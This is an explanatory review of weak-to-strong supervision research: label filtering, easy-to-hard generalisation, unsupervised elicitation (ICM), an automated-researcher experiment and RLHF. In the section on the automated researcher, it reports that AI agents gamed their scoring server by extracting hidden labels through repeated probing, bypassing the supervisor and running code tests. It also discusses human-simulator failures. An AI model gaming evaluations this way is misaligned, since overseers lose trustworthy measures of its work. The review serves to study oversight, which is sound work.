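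Somerstep and colleagues treat weak fine-tuning as a compromise between the pretrained model's own data and the weak labels. If the right answer is 10, the pretrained model's answer is 13 and the supervisor's is 12, any compromise lies between 12 and 13, and more data only fixes its position more precisely. Errors in opposite directions might cancel on one question, but in general they won't cancel on every question. So the student doesn't converge on the truth, however many labels it gets. They prove that the same holds if the pretrained model first rewrites the weak labels.

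Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge, which takes the styles of answering from the pretrained model and only their proportions from the supervisor. The procedure requires separating the styles and matching them between the two models, and they call it idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. In a small test, they taught GPT-4o-mini a persona by sorting its own answers into clusters and fine-tuning it on the cluster most like the weak labels. It learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on the weak labels themselves made it less accurate.

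This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because a student can beat its supervisor without reaching the truth. The model that marked typed essays cut the teacher's error from 5 to 1, but a million more essays would not have brought it to 0. And the student in Somerstep and colleagues' theory can express the supervisor's flaws, which is the case where the misfit bound does not guarantee any gain.

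Wu and Sahai's student can also express its supervisor's flaws, yet it approaches perfect accuracy. It always has fewer labels than signals, so it never gets enough information to copy the flaws. Somerstep and colleagues instead keep the number of things to learn fixed while the labels increase without limit, so their student eventually learns the flaws as precisely as everything else. Real fine-tuning is somewhere in between, with a limited number of labels and a very large model, but a real supervisor's flaws may be much simpler to learn than Wu and Sahai's scattered ones.

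### How far this applies to language models

The misfit bound comes closest to real practice when developers train only a model's last layer to predict a number. Charikar and colleagues tried this with small language models that scored school essays and French reviews of public services, and the gain again roughly followed the misfit. Full fine-tuning changes the signals, and a large model can often reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly. Which answers it doesn't copy then depends on how training proceeds and when it stops, which the bound doesn't cover. Wu and Sahai argue that their theory still applies if fine-tuning barely changes the model's weights, because the model then behaves much like a weighted sum of fixed signals.

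The experiments can't yet show which explanation is right for language models. Oh and colleagues' account predicts that too much training on weak labels will hurt a student, while Wu and Sahai's account and the September 2026 one predict harm from too many weak labels. Several of these mechanisms may well operate at once.

All of them also leave open how a large model represents human supervisors' errors. If a model can easily express a common human misconception, the misfit bound does not guarantee any improvement.

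## Training only on labels that are likely to be right

A developer who can't correct a supervisor's mistakes may still avoid many of them by discarding the labels that look doubtful. The student then has to extend what it learns from the remaining labels to the cases whose labels were discarded. For the moderator who takes sarcasm literally, the developer would train only on his labels for plainly worded comments and rely on the student, whose pretraining data included plenty of sarcasm, to recognise a sarcastic insult as abuse.

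Developers can select individual labels, keeping those the supervisor seems surest of. Or they can keep only the kinds of case that people judge well, which are usually the easy ones. They then hope for *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model trained on easy cases also does well on hard ones.

### Keeping the labels the supervisor is sure of

A weak model gives a probability with each answer, so it is easy to keep only its most confident labels. Burns and colleagues tried this on language tasks and chess, keeping the top 5% to 20% of each class. It helped only when the labels were very bad, with about 60% of them right, and stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were right. The supervisors' confidence usually matched their accuracy, so unreliable confidence was not the problem. The filter probably discarded too much useful training data. It removed at least four fifths of the examples,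 and a weak supervisor tends to be most confident on those from which a strong student has least to learn.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues got much more out of filtering by estimating each label's reliability from the supervisor's internal signals. They call the estimate a *trust function*. It works like this:

1. The supervisor, a small language model, answers questions from a related dataset with known answers, and the experimenters mark each answer right or wrong.
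2. They also save the signals in the supervisor's last layer at the final word or symbol of each answer. For the smallest Qwen3 model, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. They train a small separate network to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the trust score.
4. The supervisor labels new questions, this time without known answers. The trust function scores every label, and the experimenters keep the highest-scoring ones.
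5. The student trains on those labels alone.

The method therefore needs correct answers for a related task, but not for the new questions. For multiple-choice questions, the team trained the trust function on a large collection called MMLU and applied it to five others. For competition mathematics, they trained it on easier problems. For chess, they trained it on separate puzzles from the same source.

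Each trust function was measured by how often it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would get 50%. On chess, the result was 76% with 100 marked answers, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. But the marked answers have to come from the same type of task. A trust function trained on chess reached only 56% on multiple-choice questions.

The filter could be remarkably effective. One chess supervisor solved only 6.9% of puzzles, yet about 95% of the labels that the experimenters kept from it were correct. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of unselected weak labels, trusted weak labels and correct labels. The last two columns give the performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from the published scores:

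| Task | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Unselected labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels | PGR, unselected | PGR, trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
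| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| School competition mathematics | Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% | −0.07 | 0.92 |

The Llama student is the clearest success. Training on unselected labels lowered its score from the initial 45.8%, while training on trusted labels produced most of the improvement that correct labels would have. The OLMo2 general-knowledge student also gained more than its PGR suggests. Training on unselected labels raised its score by less than one point, and training on trusted labels raised it by about seven.

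The general-knowledge results need some caution because the trust function may have trained on some of the questions it scored. MMLU's training set of about 100,000 questions draws partly on ARC and OpenBookQA. On three of the five collections (two parts of the ARC science questions, and OpenBookQA), the trust function for the Qwen3 supervisor separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. It did less well on the other two, SciQ (85%) and SocialIQA (76%). These two are safer tests, and filtering helped on them too. The 8B student's share of the possible training gain rose from 56% to 78% on SciQ and from 86% to 98% on SocialIQA.

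### What "near-lossless" means

Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe their method as near-lossless, by which they mean that a statistical test finds no significant difference between a student trained on trusted labels and one trained on the same number of correct labels. They found no significant difference in nine of their 21 comparisons. Students trained on trusted labels did significantly better in five and significantly worse in seven, including the two larger OLMo2 students on chess, which scored about 12 and 13 points lower than their counterparts trained on correct labels.

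A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none. The experiment allowed at most 2,000 correct labels for each general-knowledge collection, so the comparison also doesn't show how much better a student would do with more.

Nor did the experiments do entirely without correct answers to the new questions. The team used them to decide how many general-knowledge labels to keep, though not which ones. For real use, they suggest checking a small sample of labels instead. If *n* of the checked labels score above some threshold, the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

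observed share of wrong labels + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ. With 480 such labels and δ = 10%, the added margin is about 5 percentage points. A developer who will accept 10% wrong labels therefore needs to see no more than about 5% wrong in the sample. On chess, with 3,000 checked puzzles, this rule kept 16% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. The guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, though. After a strict correction for trying 3,000 thresholds, the best limit the team could guarantee was about 15%.

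On chess, four of the five Qwen3 students did better with trusted weak labels than with correct ones. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. When the team corrected the 5% of kept labels that disagreed with the answer key, the largest student solved 43.6% of the test puzzles instead of 44.1%. It solved 39.9% when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with correct labels. The kept puzzles were easier than average, but that doesn't explain the result, because the same student solved only 35.9% when trained on random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty and unselected weak labels.

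Filtering also made it more useful to increase model size in small steps, with each trained student supervising the next larger one. The largest student solved 48.2% of the puzzles when each step used only trusted labels, compared with 39.1% when the labels were unfiltered.

All of these supervisors were language models. Human labellers have no last layer to save, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

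### Training on easy cases

With human supervisors, it is more practical to select cases they are likely to label correctly than to select the correct labels afterward. People can label easy cases accurately, so the question is how well a student model trained on those cases can handle harder ones.

Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how people fare against them. They fine-tuned models on correctly labelled puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300. Fine-tuning raised the models' average scores, and the benefit often reached puzzles rated 1500 or more. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did no better than before, or slightly worse.

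On language tasks, the same team rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently answer it. With every label correct and the number of examples held fixed, including harder examples in the training set generally raised accuracy. Leaving out hard examples can therefore lower accuracy by itself, although large models trained on easy examples often did well.

Two papers from early 2024 were more optimistic. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used questions ranging from third-grade science to college science and mathematics. They mostly tested Llama-2-70B, showing it eight or ten solved examples or fine-tuning it on 160. Their measure uses scores on hard questions only:

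(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

The share of the gain recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, and it fell as the gap in difficulty between the training examples and the test questions grew. For college questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Training on easy examples could even work better than training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, a model trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than one trained on hard questions. Such error rates are realistic for expert subjects. But scoring the models requires correct answers to the hard questions, so the experiments cover only questions that people can answer. Hase and colleagues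 also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that judging a solution is easier than writing one. The researchers trained an evaluator on competition problems from the three easier of five difficulty levels, then used its scores to train a model that writes solutions. That model solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of this kind, which had learned from all five levels.

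Nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems, where training with the evaluator raised the score from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the two harder levels, the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of 262. The evaluator helped more on hard problems when it only chose among finished attempts. In a test on programming problems, a larger model solved 3.3% of medium-hard problems with a single attempt and 10.7% when an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts.

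Later work found tighter limits. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for models from the recorded answers of thousands of them. Their formula gives the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β))

They fitted both numbers to the records and sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. Training on the easiest group often helped with the next few groups, but the benefit faded as the questions got harder, and some models scored lower than they had before fine-tuning.

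This test is stricter than Hase and colleagues' comparison of easy and hard, but it has weaknesses. Some groups held only about 75 to 130 questions, and the models had already learned to follow instructions, so there may have been little left to elicit. The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on 802 simpler problems improved on more complex ones under every method tested except supervised fine-tuning.

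### Knowing which cases to keep

All of these methods require someone to know which cases are easy or which labels are sound. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings poorly predict which questions are hard for models. School grade, question length and similar measures mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models, and the strongest correlation on any benchmark was 0.56.

That matters less for supervision than it might seem, because whether human labels are right depends on how hard the questions are for humans. It could even help if the questions people find easy include many that models find hard, since a student trained on them would get practice across much of the range of difficulty it faces. This may partly explain why Hase and colleagues, who mostly used human measures of difficulty, got better results.

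A supervisor's confidence is a less dependable way to choose labels. The moderator who takes sarcasm literally may be sure of his reading, in which case a confidence filter keeps his worst labels. Something similar seems to have happened when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a Llama student on the labels to which the Gemma supervisor gave the highest probability. The student scored 41.3%, lower than with unselected labels. Agreement between supervisors is not a safe test either, because two supervisors can make the same mistake. Keeping only the labels on which two weak models agreed raised the larger OLMo2 student's general-knowledge score from 74.7% to 76.7%, but lowered the largest Qwen3 student's from 86.0% to 85.1%.

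*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the student to decide which weak labels to train on. The student learns to predict whether it can answer a question. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer; otherwise, it trains on the weak label. This avoids relying on the supervisor's confidence, but the student's predictions about its own ability can also be wrong.

Even a perfect selection of easy cases would not rule out the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, because the simulator gives the right answer whenever people do.

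*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this kind of failure on datasets in which something stands out more than truth, such as what people believe, a text's political leaning or its mood. It also used datasets whose training examples were mostly correct, so the model had few incorrect ones to learn from. Every existing easy-to-hard method tested did significantly worse on these datasets than on ones without such difficulties.

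## Correcting weak labels with what the model already knows

A developer who discards a doubtful label also loses a case that the student might have got right. The developer can instead replace the label with a better guess, using both the supervisor's answer and the student's own as evidence. The confidence loss does roughly this by mixing the student's rounded answer into the training target. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* keeps the student's own labels for questions it seems able to answer correctly, and adjusts the remaining weak labels to fit those of related questions.

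### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) rely most on the student model, because their method uses no labels from a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes the method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict one another. A pretrained model labels a set of cases in this way, and the developers then fine-tune it on those labels.

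Suppose a model has to mark four claims as true or false. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other says that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logically, only one claim in each pair can be true. If honesty and correct code are marked as more harmless, both labels follow from the ordinary idea of harmlessness, so a model that sees one can predict the other. If honesty and cheating on tests are marked as more harmless, no familiar idea connects the labels, and each makes the other look surprising.

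The score for a whole set of labels is

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its case, all the other labelled cases)) − number of contradictions

The model calculates each probability with the other labelled cases in its prompt. The weight α is usually 50. Nobody could score every possible set, since even 1,000 true-or-false cases have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so ICM builds up a good set step by step:

1. Label a few cases at random, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
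2. Pick another case, favouring those with a logical link to cases that already have labels. The search can also return to a labelled case and change its label.
3. Give the case the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
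6. Repeat from step 2 until the cases have labels, then fine-tune the model on them.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its first random guesses. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth. The search averaged two to four steps per case.

### Matching ground truth without using it

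These are the accuracies that Llama 3.1 models reached with ICM's labels and with labels from other sources:

| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one human label per pair) |
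| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (ground truth) |

The blog task is the most relevant to whether a model can exceed its supervisors, because people are bad at it but the correct answers are known from the gender each blogger stated. Wen and colleagues hired five annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing. The annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, and on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs meant as examples for the model. The model was right about 80% of the time when its prompt contained either its own labels or the ground truth, and did much worse with the annotators' labels.

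To test whether any labels of similar accuracy would have done as well, Wen and colleagues also made sets exactly as accurate as ICM's but with errors scattered at random. Models prompted with those sets did clearly worse. Random errors are usually the less harmful kind, but a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, so the correct labels have less chance to outweigh the wrong ones. ICM's errors are also presumably ones the model would make anyway, so seeing them in the prompt does little further harm.

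Finally, they used a faster version of ICM to train a chat assistant. Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies for the assistant's reward model. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the results measure agreement with the company's existing standard, not with ground truth.

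The comparison also depends on how many human labels a developer can afford. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 of ICM's labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but lost on average to one trained on 5,000 human labels. *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* announced an earlier version of the work, which used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the unsupervised assistant beat its human-supervised counterpart. The unsupervised method lost this lead when the team moved to a stronger model, but they still expect it to win once models are far better than people at the task.

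### A preference for the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that ICM would fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

ICM could hardly have done otherwise. A second person, who dislikes the sun, could give the model the same poems and instructions. ICM would then receive the same input and return the same labels. Every label that is right for one person is wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. If the labels are 70% accurate for one person, they are 30% accurate for the other. No improvement in the model can change this, because the input doesn't show whether the person likes the sun.

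Labels from someone who always prefers the poem with the sun in it could also score well, because a few examples in the prompt would make the rest easy to predict. But nothing leads the search to those labels, and the pretrained model already associates good poems with other qualities. Wen and colleagues say that the concept behind the labels has to be *salient* to the pretrained model, meaning that the model readily uses it when it reads the task. Mathematical correctness is salient when the task is to check a sum, but one person's private taste isn't salient when the task is to compare poems.

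*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states this condition mathematically. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any labels, and proves that methods of this kind succeed when the prior is a good approximation to the process that produces the right answers. The prior is a bad approximation when poems are judged by whether they are about the sun.

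### How much of the method does the work

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, published by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues in January 2026, is a critical follow-up to the ICM paper and shares a co-author with it. It tests how well parts of ICM work without the computationally intensive search for labels that predict one another.

Putting two examples with random labels in the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between an unprompted model and one that had seen many correct labels. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of question it faces and how to answer. Using the model's predictions as the next round's examples, while forcing them to be consistent, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on labels made this way closed 91% to 99%.

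ICM's near-perfect scores are less remarkable than they look, because cruder methods come close to them on the same tasks. This weakens the result on the blog task most. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model was already right on about 75% of pairs with no examples, where the original paper reported about 65%. They suspect that a difference in the prompts explains part of the gap. Correct labels raised their figure only to about 78%. The model easily beat the annotators' 60% even before ICM had labelled anything.

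They also found that ICM's consistency check leaked label information in the misconceptions task, because it grouped the answers to each question by whether they were true. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all officially wrong. The check required all four to get the same label, so a model that correctly labeled London as wrong would also label the other three correctly. ICM's 90.9% on this task is therefore not clean evidence of what a method can achieve without external labels.

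Results with more training data also limit the claim to match ground truth. The original experiments used about 2,000 training cases. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM itself at that size. They think that longer training teaches the model new things, and that the model's own labels can't do this.

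They also failed to reproduce some of ICM's results using the published code and settings that the original team confirmed. On chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 cases. On blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Someone without ground-truth labels would not know to stop the search at the peak.

A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* who was mentoring follow-up work first called the result very exciting, but later said they had become more sceptical that mutual predictability matters much. Wen has defended the general approach online, arguing that eliciting what a model knows is a separate problem from overseeing it, and that elicitation methods could scale to superhuman models. That may be right, but it doesn't address the failed reproductions or the leak.

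### When something other than truth stands out

On the poems, the model found nothing useful and scored at chance. A worse failure would be to find a different concept from the one the developers wanted and label every case by it. Consistency alone cannot prevent this. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, searches a model's internal activity for a signal that gives opposite, confident answers to a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy that requirement as well as knowledge does, and reports experiments in which such methods picked up whatever feature was most prominent. Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability partly to solve this problem.

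It isn't clear that choosing labels that are coherent with one another leads to the truth. Labels based on what most people believe would also predict one another very well. If a popular belief is wrong and comes more readily to the model than the truth, the chosen labels can be coherent but wrong. The model would then be a human simulator, giving the answers people would give, even though no human labels were used.

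*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this danger with the method that feeds a model's predictions back as examples, which is related to ICM but takes less compute, and with several methods that read a model's internal signals. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten points, whereas adding stray punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than five. In another test, the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

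*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same experiments and adds that when the data mixed maths with political opinion questions, the feedback method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Ideally it would have treated them as uncertain, since those questions have no agreed answer.

A little supervision sometimes helped. One task was to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing almost only safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a trivial task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. None of these experiments included ICM or any fine-tuning, so they show a serious risk for this family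 of methods but don't settle how well ICM would perform.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same knowledge in another way. During training, the model is told how good the oversight is in each case, from poor to better. In use, it is prompted for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would approve, in the hope that it can generalise beyond the evaluators it was trained with.

### Nine agents and a measurable problem

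The other option is to keep the supervisor's labels and work out when to trust them. There are many ways to do that, and Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026. Jiaxin Wen, first author on the ICM paper, also led this project.

With Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the researchers' own best performance gap recovered (PGR) on chat preferences was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a different, vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a place to exchange code. They could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. In five days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

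The starting directions mattered. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under three times the human figure, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Most of the methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe compare the weak labels with information already in the student. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a truth-like signal inside the student, gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it, and then adjusts the student so that swapping the two replies doesn't change its verdict. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit how the student groups similar cases.

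### The EM posterior

A third method, which the agents named the *EM posterior*, reached 0.78 and is the clearest example of using a label as a clue. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, the type of algorithm that Dawid and Skene applied to doctors' assessments. The method has four parts.

Before any fine-tuning, the student compares each pair of replies several times, for instance with three wordings of the question and the replies in both orders. The average of its answers is the prior probability that reply A is better.

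The method estimates how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. These rates can vary with how confident the supervisor is, how strongly the student favors one answer, how consistent the student is across wordings, and whether the student and supervisor agree. Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the method chooses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

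*Bayes' rule.* If the supervisor has picked B, then

P(A is better | supervisor picked B) = p·a / [p·a + (1−p)·b]

where p is the student's prior for A, a is the chance that the supervisor picks B when A is better, and b is the chance that it picks B when B is better.

*Retraining.* The method adjusts how sharp the updated probabilities are and trains the student on them. It then uses the student's new predictions to help re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and the labels, and trains the student again. It does this twice.

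These made-up cases show what Bayes' rule does when the supervisor has picked B:

| Situation | Prior for A (p) | Picks B when A is better (a) | Picks B when B is better (b) | Updated probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable supervisor | 85% | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Reliable supervisor | 85% | 5% | 95% | 23% |
| Supervisor who guesses | 85% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Student with no clear view | 52% | 40% | 70% | 38% |

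With the unreliable supervisor, the calculation gives 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 for A and 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 for B. The probability of A is therefore 0.34/0.445, or 76%, so the student uses A instead of the supervisor's label, B. Suppose that after retraining, the student's own probability for A is 90%, and the estimated chance that the supervisor wrongly picks B in such cases rises to 45%. The same calculation then gives A a probability of 85%.

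Unlike ICM, this method could teach the student a preference for the sun in poems. When the student has no clear view on a pair of poems, the supervisor's choice decides the label, so the student would train on labels that favour the sun.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm got its first guesses from a majority of doctors. Here there is only one supervisor, so the student supplies the first guesses, and its mistakes can mislead the algorithm just as a mistaken majority would. If the student gives the wrong answer, A, a probability of 85% and the unreliable supervisor also picks A, that probability rises to 92%. If the supervisor correctly picks B, the method may count that as an error by the supervisor.

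*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) applies the same rule to labels that look suspicious. For each possible label, it multiplies one model's estimate that the label is true by another model's estimate of how such a case gets mislabelled, then keeps the label with the highest product.

### What the score of 0.97 depends on

The EM posterior runs without true labels, but the agents found it, like everything else they tried, using a score that the server calculated from true labels. A developer whose model humans could not judge would have no such score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set more like a tuning set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Part of the 0.97 is therefore likely to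 be luck selected by repeated scoring.

The comparison with the human researchers is also uneven, because they tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spent 800 hours on the work.

Some agents exploited the set-up. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs against tests instead of predicting whether they worked, or identified which model had written each program and which models were usually correct. Agents also extracted true labels from the server for the five cases they were least sure of, by changing one prediction at a time and inferring that the new label was correct if the score went up. The researchers had not foreseen these exploits. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and the team had chosen chat preferences for the main search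 because they were harder to cheat on.

Better evidence comes from testing the finished methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The team allowed some retuning of settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code, and the code score was still about twice the human baseline. Another method reached 0.75 on maths but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much weaker on code. Any method that lets the student overrule its supervisor is likely to fail in this way where the student knows little.

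The last trial was on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. According to the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, it tested the EM posterior, whose PGR had been 0.78. The gain was 0.5 points, within the range of chance. The report does not include a production trial of the method that scored 0.97, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

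They attribute this to the pretrained model's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct many labels. This corresponds to the last row of the table of made-up cases, where a prior of 52% leaves the decision to the supervisor. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked it only for a one-word answer, A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. This is plausible but untested. They also accept a less favorable explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

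Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single score to improve, and says that most alignment problems don't. It hopes a method that works across many tasks could eventually train agents to judge research that is harder to score. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that nobody can directly measure whether a method has carried over to tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, so researchers would have to predict it. It adds that when agents are trained to win human approval, their mistakes will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

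Newer work has improved the human comparison but is still limited to problems that can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares agents with 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure they worked on. It covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and does not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

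## Training on judgements of the model's own output

So far the supervisor has mostly supplied answers for a model to learn from. Chatbot developers also have the model write the answers while people only judge them. This can improve a model more than copying can, because people often recognise a better answer than they could have written. But people's mistakes also affect the model differently, and more dangerously, when they judge answers than when they write them.

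### Why a judge can teach more than a demonstrator

Suppose an editor wants a model to write headlines. Only one in five of her own headlines is good, and a model that imitates them exactly does no better. But when she sees a good headline next to a bad one, she picks the good one 80% of the time. This model writes two headlines for each story, she picks one, and the developers train the model on her picks. Both headlines are good 4% of the time and exactly one is good 32% of the time, so the share of good headlines among her picks is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.8, or about 30%. If the model learns to write headlines of that quality and the developers repeat the process, the share rises to 42%, then 57%, then 71%, although the editor has not improved at writing or judging headlines.

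In general, if a share p of the model's answers is good and the judge picks the good one of a mixed pair with probability q, one round raises p by

p(1−p)(2q−1)

This is above zero whenever the judge does better than a coin toss. The formula assumes that her mistakes are random.

Imitation has other weaknesses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* points out that a model trained to predict human text is penalised for choosing a different synonym just as it is for making up a fact, and that it learns from the poor examples along with the good ones. Comparisons are also practical for tasks where a good demonstration would take great skill or a very long time.

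### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The summarisation study, published by OpenAI in 2020, used it like this:

1. *Outputs.* Take a post from the website Reddit and collect several summaries of it, some written by versions of the model and one by the person who wrote the post.
2. *Comparisons.* Show people two of the summaries and ask which is better.
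3. *Reward model.* Train a second model to give each summary a score r, so that the summaries people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. *Optimisation.* Let the first model write new summaries, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

The penalty in step 3 is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

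If the chosen summary scores two points higher than the other, the reward model in effect predicts an 88% chance that a person would choose it, and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is 2.13.

In step 4, the model does not receive the whole score. It receives

r − β·log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

With the study's β of 0.05, a summary that has become a hundred times more likely loses 0.23 points. This penalty discourages the model from repeatedly writing one kind of summary and from producing kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on.

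The team collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model about ten times that size, trained only to imitate the posters, won 43% of the time. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

The judges often disagreed. On one set of comparisons, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

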